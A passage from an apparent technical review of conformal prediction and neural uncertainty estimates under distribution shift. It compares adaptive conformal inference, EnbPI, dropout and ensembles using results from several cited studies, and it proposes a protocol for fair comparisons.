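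The delay matters much more just after a change. At a horizon of 96, nearly a hundred intervals can miss before the first of those misses affects the width. The adjustment can also overshoot, because misses from the previous 96 steps keep widening the interval after it is wide enough. Each miss adds 0.0018 to both ends, so 96 misses add about 0.17 at each end. The average interval in the tests was only 1.2 wide.

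Even so, the updates helped on real data. Huang and Qiu first trained a small network to predict the size of a forecaster's errors from its internal features, then tested the resulting intervals with and without updates. Across their 12 datasets, the updates raised average coverage from 84% to 89%, against a target of 90%, and made the intervals 14% wider. The gain was largest for variables that the original intervals had covered poorly. Coverage for the worst-covered electricity customer rose from 40% to 85%.

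If no outcomes arrive, ACI never updates and is the same as split conformal prediction. If only some arrive, the guarantee applies only to those forecasts, and coverage of the rest can be anything. For example, to run ACI every hour, the operator of the low-cost air-quality sensor would need hourly readings from the reference analyser, which would make the sensor's estimates unnecessary. Occasional reference readings could still correct the intervals, but more slowly.

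### Other ways to use recent outcomes

ACI uses only whether an interval missed, so a narrow miss and a large one have the same effect. Methods that keep the errors can also use their size. EnbPI, one of the methods that Stocker and colleagues review, trains an ensemble on bootstrap samples and measures the error on each training point using only the models that did not train on it. These errors form a calibration set without holding out any data. As outcomes arrive, new errors replace the oldest ones.

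With a window of 100 errors and a 90% level, the width starts to reflect the new conditions once about ten larger errors have entered the window. A shorter window would react sooner, but its quantile would be noisier. EnbPI has approximately correct coverage for stable series whose dependence on the past fades, but it lacks ACI's guarantee for arbitrary sequences. It also gives every forecast the same width, whereas an extension, SPCI, predicts the quantile of the next error.

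Weights that decay with age phase out old errors gradually instead of dropping them at a cutoff, as a window does. But older errors can be more relevant than recent ones, for example when today's heatwave resembles one from two years ago more than it resembles last week's weather. HopCPT, another method in the review, uses a neural network to find similar past situations and gives their errors more weight.

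To avoid choosing a single step size, AgACI runs several copies of ACI with different values of γ and averages their intervals, giving more weight to the copies that have recently done best. Gibbs and Candès take a related approach in a follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Shrinking γ over time also steadies the intervals but slows the response to a late shift. Conformal PID control, based on the controllers engineers use to regulate machines, adds two terms to the update. One responds to accumulated past misses. The other responds to a forecast of the next error, so the interval can widen before a predictable rise in error, such as one every Friday.

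For series with change points, Sun and Yu combine online conformal prediction with a model that predicts which state the series is in. The interval can then widen as soon as a familiar change occurs, rather than after several misses.

### A sudden shift in the mean

Stocker and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated series of 900 points, with 300 each for training, calibration and testing. In one experiment, the mean rose at the first test point by one standard deviation of the noise and stayed there. They repeated it 50 times with a 90% coverage target and never refitted the forecasting model.

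| Method | Average coverage after the shift |
|---|---|
| Split conformal, all 300 calibration points | about 84% |
| Split conformal, last 50 calibration points | 81% |
| ACI | near 90% |
| EnbPI | near 90% |
| Decaying weights | near 90% |

If the predictions had not moved at all, split conformal prediction would have covered 74% of outcomes, assuming normal errors. It covered 84%, probably because the model predicts each value from recent ones, which had also risen. Coverage of 84% corresponds to a remaining bias of about 0.6 standard deviations.

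The method with 50 points always used the last 50 errors from before the shift, although it is sometimes described as a moving window. Those errors contained no information about the new mean. Having so few of them can explain why the method did worse than ordinary split conformal prediction. Even without a shift, only 88% of new errors fall below the 45th smallest of 50 errors on average, and a bias of 0.6 standard deviations would lower that to about 82%.

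Some of the successes are harder to explain. ACI had coverage near 90% with all three step sizes tested (γ = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01). But with γ = 0.001, the working α would fall by only about 0.02 over 300 forecasts, so average coverage should be about 85%, barely better than split conformal prediction. The larger step sizes should give about 87% to 89%. The success of the decaying weights is even more puzzling because, according to the paper's description, they applied only to errors from before the shift, and no weighting of those errors could reveal the new bias. The simulation is good evidence that old errors alone are not enough, but weaker evidence of how well each alternative works.

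Without a shift, ordinary split conformal prediction, ACI, EnbPI and the weighted methods all covered close to 90% of outcomes. EnbPI had the widest intervals, so updating can lead to wider intervals when the data are stable.

### Average coverage and rolling coverage

Rolling coverage is coverage over a short, moving window of forecasts, such as the last 100. It can reveal a month of low coverage that the overall average hides.

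Gibbs and Candès measured rolling coverage over 500 trading days for volatility forecasts of 12 stocks, and highlighted four on which a fixed α had clearly failed. On those four, ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected around 90% if misses were independent. Coverage with a fixed α fell far below that range, especially for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. Both versions refitted the model and refreshed the errors every day, so the improvement came from changing α.

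They repeated the comparison for vote counts in about 3,000 American counties, ordered to imitate election night. The fixed version's coverage dropped whenever results began to arrive from a new time zone, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%.

The stock results depended heavily on the score. Gibbs and Candès had divided each error by the volatility the model predicted for that day. When they used the raw error instead, ACI's rolling coverage swung much more widely. Dividing by predicted volatility removes most of the rapid changes in error size, leaving slower ones for ACI to correct.

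*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* takes this idea further. It first divides each forecast error by the spread that the forecasting model predicted. It then predicts how large the next scaled error will be, using a standard model of changing volatility called GARCH:

s²(t) = ω + a·e²(t−1) + b·s²(t−1).

Here e is the scaled error, s is the factor that multiplies the next interval's width, and ω, a and b are fitted to past errors. Suppose ω = 0.1, a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and the previous factor was 1. A scaled error of 2 makes the next interval 1.3 times as wide, and an error of 5 makes it 2.4 times as wide. With an 80% target, normal errors and γ = 0.005, ACI would widen its next interval by about 1% after either miss.

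The study used an 80% target because the forecasters supplied only the 10th to 90th percentiles. It measured rolling error as the root-mean-square gap between the target and coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts. The table shows results for Chronos forecasts of the Colorado River's flow, one to four steps ahead.

| Intervals | Average coverage | Rolling error | Median width (cubic feet per second) |
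|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos alone | 82.2% | 8.9 points | 1,056 |
| ACI | 80.4% | 19.2 points | 1,226 |
| Volatility-corrected | 80.3% | 6.2 points | 938 |

ACI's average coverage almost matched the target. But its coverage over a rolling window of 100 forecasts was typically 19 percentage points off, and its intervals were wider than the others. If misses were independent, the rolling error would be 4 points. Runs of dependent misses would raise it, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, because the corrected intervals had a much smaller rolling error on the same data.

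Across all 36 combinations of dataset, forecaster and range of horizons, ACI kept average coverage between about 77% and 81%, while the forecasters' own intervals went as low as 66%. But ACI had a larger rolling error than those intervals in every combination. Part of the reason may be its step size of 0.005. At that size, ACI takes about 140 forecasts to close half of a gap in coverage, which is longer than the window over which the study measured rolling coverage. Other step sizes changed the results somewhat, but none consistently brought ACI close to the volatility correction.

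The correction assumes that error sizes follow a GARCH pattern, and it has no guarantee for arbitrary data. Its predictions also drift back towards average volatility at longer horizons. For 95% intervals, its advantage was smaller beyond the first four steps, and ACI became competitive on the river data.

Huang and Qiu found a similar weakness in ACI on their 12 datasets. Average coverage was between 87% and 90%, but over runs of 100 steps the average gap from 90% was usually 6 to 11 points. Their own method did only slightly better. Strong dependence between misses could produce gaps of this size even if the intervals were correct, so these figures alone don't prove that ACI adapted too slowly.

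### When the model has little left to offer

After a severe shift, an online method can reach the right coverage with predictions that are almost uninformative. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested ACI on eight supply-chain tasks, using orders from the Covid-19 pandemic. Each task was to predict a label for an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained boosted decision trees on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July and tested them on later orders. The models returned sets of labels instead of intervals, with a coverage target of 90%.

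On three of the tasks, coverage collapsed. ACI, which learns from the true labels as they arrive, recovered much of the loss.

| Prediction | Possible labels | Coverage without ACI | Gain from ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 12% | 72 points |
| Payment terms | 137 | 14% | 60 points |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 22% | 48 points |

The first figure for each task is an average over 50 training runs, and the gain comes from ten separate runs, so adding the two gives only a rough idea of the final coverage. The gains are still large, but they required large prediction sets. For sales groups, the sets contained 74% to 89% of all labels, or roughly 340 to 410 of them. Lee judged the adapted sets usable only for shipping conditions, where they contained about 30% of the 45 labels. On the five tasks with smaller losses, ACI made little difference.

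The sets became so large because the models gave high probabilities to the wrong labels and ranked the right one far down. For sales groups and shipping conditions, the most important input was a sales document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and the test data. ACI can enlarge the set until it includes the right label, but it can't improve the ranking. Similarly, in regression, an inaccurate prediction needs a very wide interval to cover the true value.

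Retraining the model every quarter, the obvious alternative to recalibrating, did not reliably restore coverage either. For shipping conditions, it raised coverage by 19 percentage points, but this was a single run and the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For sales groups, coverage rose from 0% to 2%.

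## Are the comparisons with conformal methods fair?

Many published comparisons can't show how much calibration contributes, because the methods also differ in their model, their data or their treatment of noise. Three recent studies isolate its effect better by comparing different intervals around the same network. Calibration raised coverage by one to six percentage points for 90% intervals on electricity prices, and by 13 to 35 points for 80% dropout intervals without a noise term. None of the three measured how much calibration helps a neural network after a real shift in the data when the calibration is fixed before deployment.

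### What a comparison has to hold equal

The base model matters most to whether these comparisons are fair. In the October 2026 engineering benchmark, split conformal prediction and CQR used boosted decision trees, while dropout and the ensemble used neural networks. Under the severe shift, dropout covered 65% of values and CQR 56%, but this gap is weak evidence about calibration because trees can't extrapolate a trend. CQR covered none of the fast yachts and 4% of the highly glazed buildings, so even full coverage on the other five datasets would have given it an average of only 72%. CQR's intervals had the same average width as dropout's, 31% of the target's range.

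Lawal and colleagues also tested quantile trees and a Gaussian process with and without conformal calibration. Under the severe shift, the calibrated versions had modestly higher coverage, but their intervals were 24% wider for the trees and 20% wider for the Gaussian process. Even these pairs don't match exactly, because the calibrated versions trained on only 80% of the rows and kept the rest for calibration.

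The calibrated version can't train on the rows held out for calibration. If both versions train on the same 80% of the data, the difference between their results shows the effect of calibration alone. If the uncalibrated version trains on every row, the comparison instead shows which version makes better use of a fixed amount of data. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give different results.

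The calibration set also needs at least nine points for a split conformal interval at the 90% level to be finite. Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2024), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction*, calibrated on 2% of the test set. One of their datasets has 506 rows, so even if half were test data, the calibration set would have only five points.

Access to outcomes can give one method a large advantage. In *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025) forecast German electricity prices with neural networks and a linear model. They kept refitting the linear model on recent prices during the test year, but trained the networks only on data up to November 2022. After conformal calibration, the linear model's 90% intervals covered 91.4% of prices, while a single network's intervals covered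 87.9% despite being 26% wider. They suggest the refitting may be one reason the linear model's predictions were more accurate. An online conformal method likewise uses outcomes that a frozen network does not, although one could also use them to retrain the network or rescale its variance.

Finally, every interval should include noise. Otherwise, calibration may seem to add coverage that a noise term could have supplied.

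### Scoring coverage and width together

A method can raise its coverage just by widening its intervals, so coverage alone doesn't show whether the intervals are better. Bethell and colleagues added dropout and CQR to the same quantile network and reported coverage without interval widths. On concrete strength, the 90% intervals covered 21% of values with the plain network, 72% with dropout, 90% with CQR and 93% with both. They treat the 93% as an improvement, but CQR alone had met the target, and the extra coverage may only reflect wider intervals.

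The interval score that Lawal and colleagues used for tuning, also known as the Winkler score, combines the two:

score = width + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearest bound, if it lies outside).

At a 90% level, 2/α is 20. Suppose a forecast puts tomorrow's noon electricity price between €60 and €120 per megawatt-hour. If the price is €100, the score is the interval's width, 60. If the price is €125, it is €5 above the interval, so the score is 60 + 20 × 5 = 160. Lower scores are better.

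The factor 2/α gives the correct interval the best average score. Raising the upper bound by €1 always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 whenever the price is at least €1 above the old bound. The change therefore lowers the average score only if this happens more than 5% of the time, so the best upper bound is the 95th percentile. By the same argument, the best lower bound is the 5th.

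For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the average scores at a 90% level are as follows.

| Interval | Coverage | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|
| ±1σ | 68% | 5.3σ |
| ±1.64σ | 90% | 4.1σ |
| ±3σ | 99.7% | 6.0σ |

A ranking by coverage would put the widest interval first.

The score can't replace coverage, however. Under the benchmark's mild shift, a tree-based method called NGBoost had the best average rank on the Winkler score, although its 95% intervals covered only 81% of values. Its intervals were narrow enough to make up for the misses. A few extreme outcomes can also dominate the average. If the price in the example had jumped to €800, that hour alone would have added about 1.5 to the year's average score.

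### How much of a difference is chance?

Measured coverage is an estimate with a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the true coverage and n is the number of independent cases. For 100 cases at 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points, so the measured coverage of a correct interval will often fall anywhere from 84% to 96%. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about one point.

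Correlation between misses increases the standard error because each new case adds less information. If misses on neighbouring forecasts have correlation ρ, and this decays geometrically as forecasts get further apart, n forecasts carry about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. This is why a correlation of 0.8 raised the standard error for 100 forecasts from three points to nine in the earlier example. Repeated measurements of one machine have a similar effect. If a test set has 200 rows from each of ten engines, and misses on the same engine have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 rows carry about as much information as 96 independent ones. The standard error is then about three points instead of 0.7.

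Sluijterman and colleagues point out that every test prediction comes from the same fitted model, which creates a further dependence that more test data can't remove. Their example is a straight line through the origin with a confidence interval for its slope. That interval either contains the true slope or doesn't, so in a single test set the true line lies inside the interval at every test point or at none.

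The effect is weaker for prediction intervals, because the noise is new at each point. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the fitted function has the same error at every input. If that error varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct 90% interval is ±1.84. With this interval, a model with no error would cover 93% of values, and a model that is off by 1 would cover 80%. More test data would not remove this difference, so a comparison needs several training sets as well as many test points.

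Differences in coverage between two methods are easier to measure on the same test points, because only points that one method covers and the other misses affect the result. If the methods disagree on 4% of 1,000 independent points, the difference in their coverage has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if they used separate test sets.

### One network, with and without calibration

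In the electricity study, each network predicted a mean and a noise variance for each of the next day's 24 hours. Lebedev and colleagues tested a single network, an ensemble of ten and a dropout network with 30 runs per forecast. The conformal versions kept the point predictions but discarded the predicted variances, and their half-widths came from recent absolute errors at the same hour of day. The table gives results for 90% intervals, averaged over ten repetitions, with widths in euros per megawatt-hour.

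| Network | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 81.5% | 87.9% | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 85.8% | 87.7% | 62.9 | 64.0 |
| Dropout | 87.4% | 88.2% | 61.4 | 62.9 |

Calibration raised the single network's coverage by 6.4 points and widened its intervals by 13%. The ensemble and dropout gained only one or two points, with intervals about 2% wider. Before calibration, dropout's coverage was already six points higher than the single network's, with intervals only 4% wider, partly because its predictions were more accurate. Calibration made no significant difference to the average pinball loss over 99 quantiles, which scores the whole predicted distribution.

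The conditions were not quite equal. The calibration window moved forward every day, so the conformal versions learned from test-year prices that were not available to the other networks. But the first errors in the window came from the year of data that Lebedev and colleagues had used to tune the networks, and such errors tend to be too small.

It is also doubtful that the test year was a real shift from the calibration year. The study's naive forecast repeats the price from the previous day or week. The widths of its intervals imply a typical error of about €42 in the training years and €37 in the calibration year. In the test year, its measured error was again €37. By this measure, prices had not become harder to predict, despite a spike above €800 in November 2024. Overfitting may therefore explain more of the single network's low coverage than a change in the market does.

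Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026) calibrated Monte Carlo dropout for 80% intervals in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*. The uncalibrated interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the dropout outputs. If it covers too few calibration points, their method moves to more extreme percentiles until it covers 80% of them. They repeated this on 20 random samples of 1,000 rows from each dataset, splitting each sample into 562 rows for training, 188 for calibration and 250 for testing. The last column of the table is for ordinary conformal intervals of constant width.

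| Dataset | Dropout: coverage (width) | Calibrated dropout: coverage (width) | Constant width: coverage (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67% (0.61) | 81% (0.84) | 87% (1.05) |
| Graphics-chip performance | 53% (0.52) | 77% (0.93) | 85% (0.65) |
| Superconductors | 45% (0.45) | 80% (1.09) | 79% (1.12) |
| Blog feedback | 50% (0.30) | 80% (0.64) | 83% (0.32) |
| News popularity | 68% (0.45) | 81% (0.62) | 83% (0.91) |

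Calibration restored coverage almost everywhere, but it made the intervals 38% to 142% wider. Much of the added width probably makes up for the missing noise term. The random splits also contain no shift. Nava and colleagues expect dropout to give wider intervals for unfamiliar product designs, but they leave a thorough test to future work.

Their method can't extend an interval beyond the highest and lowest dropout outputs, which could matter under a shift. If every output is too low, no choice of percentiles will reach the true value. This might already explain the 77% coverage on the graphics-chip data. With samples of this size, chance would make coverage vary by about four points between repetitions, but the average of 20 repetitions should usually fall within two points of 80%.

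### What the network's own widths add

Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, compared two ways of calibrating the same networks. One uses absolute errors, which gives every forecast the same width until the next update. The other divides each error by the spread u(x) of the dropout runs or ensemble members, takes a quantile q of these ratios and returns the interval

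prediction ± q × u(x).

The overall size of the spread no longer matters. If every spread doubled and the predictions stayed the same, q would halve and the intervals would not change. This removes one of dropout's main problems, the dependence of its interval width on the dropout rate, as long as changing the rate multiplies every spread by the same factor.

They forecast real time series one step ahead and updated the calibration errors after every outcome. The table shows average coverage of 90% intervals on two of their six collections. The test data for the daily pedestrian counts include the Covid-19 period, which is a real shift. The weekly series come from the M4 forecasting competition. The ensembles had 15 members.

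| Series and network | Ensemble, constant width | Ensemble, scaled | Dropout, constant width | Dropout, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, recurrent | 84% | 90% | 84% | 88% |
| Pedestrians, convolutional | 81% | 88% | 81% | 85% |
| Pedestrians, transformer | 80% | 89% | 80% | 85% |
| Weekly, recurrent | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Weekly, convolutional | 90% | 88% | 90% | 75% |
| Weekly, transformer | 90% | 91% | 90% | 84% |

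On the pedestrian counts, scaling interval widths by the ensemble's spread raised coverage by 6 to 9 percentage points over constant widths. Both kinds of interval used the same networks and outcomes, so the gain came from how the widths varied. A modified Winkler score also improved, from 2.13 to 1.23 for the convolutional ensemble and from 1.41 to 0.96 for the transformers, which suggests that the intervals did not gain coverage merely by being needlessly wide. On the weekly series, constant widths already met the target, and scaling by dropout's spread lowered coverage by 6 to 15 points.

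Schweizer and colleagues don't report coverage without calibration for these series, so readers can't tell what calibration added. They also dropped any series on which at least two of their models forecast the test period too poorly. This left 22 of 30 pedestrian series and may have removed the series with the most severe shifts.

The calibration stayed frozen only in a simulation. A recurrent network was trained and calibrated on a clean sine wave, then tested on a period with two new frequencies. Intervals scaled by the spread of the dropout predictions recovered acceptable coverage, but constant-width intervals and all the quantile regression intervals had too little coverage. This result agrees with how the methods work, but it comes from a single artificial wave with 216 test points.

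### The case for each side

Calibration should be added to the neural methods because it takes little compute and corrects errors that are detectable in source data. It also makes coverage vary less between training runs. In the electricity study, the standard deviation of the single network's coverage between repetitions fell from 3.6 points before calibration to 0.4 points after it. This matters because a user who trains only one network can't tell whether it was a lucky run. When the data are exchangeable, calibration also has a coverage guarantee that dropout and ensembles lack.

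One objection is that calibration can narrow intervals that were slightly too wide on source data, which removes a margin that might have helped after a shift. In the benchmark, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 96% of source values, so this margin was small.

Neural widths can rank predictions by risk, which calibration alone does not do. When q is frozen, an interval can widen after a shift only if the model's own width grows. In the engineering benchmark, the ensemble's widths still ranked its errors fairly well under the severe shift. The pedestrian results suggest that such a ranking can improve coverage even when calibration continues.

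But a network's widths can also be worse than constant widths, as dropout's were on the weekly series. In Nava and colleagues' results, constant-width intervals covered more values than calibrated dropout and were 30% narrower for graphics chips and 50% narrower for blogs. The paper doesn't specify which model produced the constant-width intervals, so part of their advantage could come from a more accurate model.

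### A fair test

The two cases are compatible, so a fair test should vary calibration and width separately. It could work as follows.

1. Divide each dataset into separate parts for training, tuning, calibration, a source test and a target test. Keep all rows from one machine in the same part, and split time series into whole weeks or longer. Choose the shift variable and several thresholds before training.
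2. Train five networks with dropout, each predicting a mean and a noise variance. Centre every interval on the average of their five means, so that only the widths differ.
3. Calculate four widths for each input: a constant, the noise alone, the noise plus the dropout spread, and the noise plus the spread between networks.
4. Test each width without calibration, with calibration frozen before the shift, and with calibration updated as outcomes arrive. Use the delay that outcomes would have in practice.
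5. Report coverage, worst-group coverage, average width and the Winkler score on the same target points, along with the share of infinite intervals.
6. Repeat everything with new training samples and random starts.

For a given width, comparing frozen calibration with none shows how much calibration adds, and comparing it with updated calibration shows how much the outcomes used for updating add. Comparing the four widths under the same calibration shows how much the networks' uncertainty estimates help. A quantile network can't share the same centre because it needs a different training loss. It should have the same layers and training rows, and researchers should report its prediction error next to its coverage.

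At a 90% level, measuring coverage with a standard error of one percentage point requires 900 independent cases in every group. If misses in neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.8, it requires about 8,100 hours of data per group, or eleven months.

Real data can't show coverage at a single input, because each input usually has only one outcome. Sluijterman and colleagues propose measuring it on a simulated copy of each dataset. They fit one random forest to the data and treat it as the true function, then fit another to the squared errors and treat it as the noise variance. They use both forests to draw new outputs for the same inputs 100 times, retrain the models each time and calculate how often the interval at each input would contain a new outcome. Training only on the younger concrete in such a copy would show separately how often each method's intervals miss at 90 days and at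 a year.
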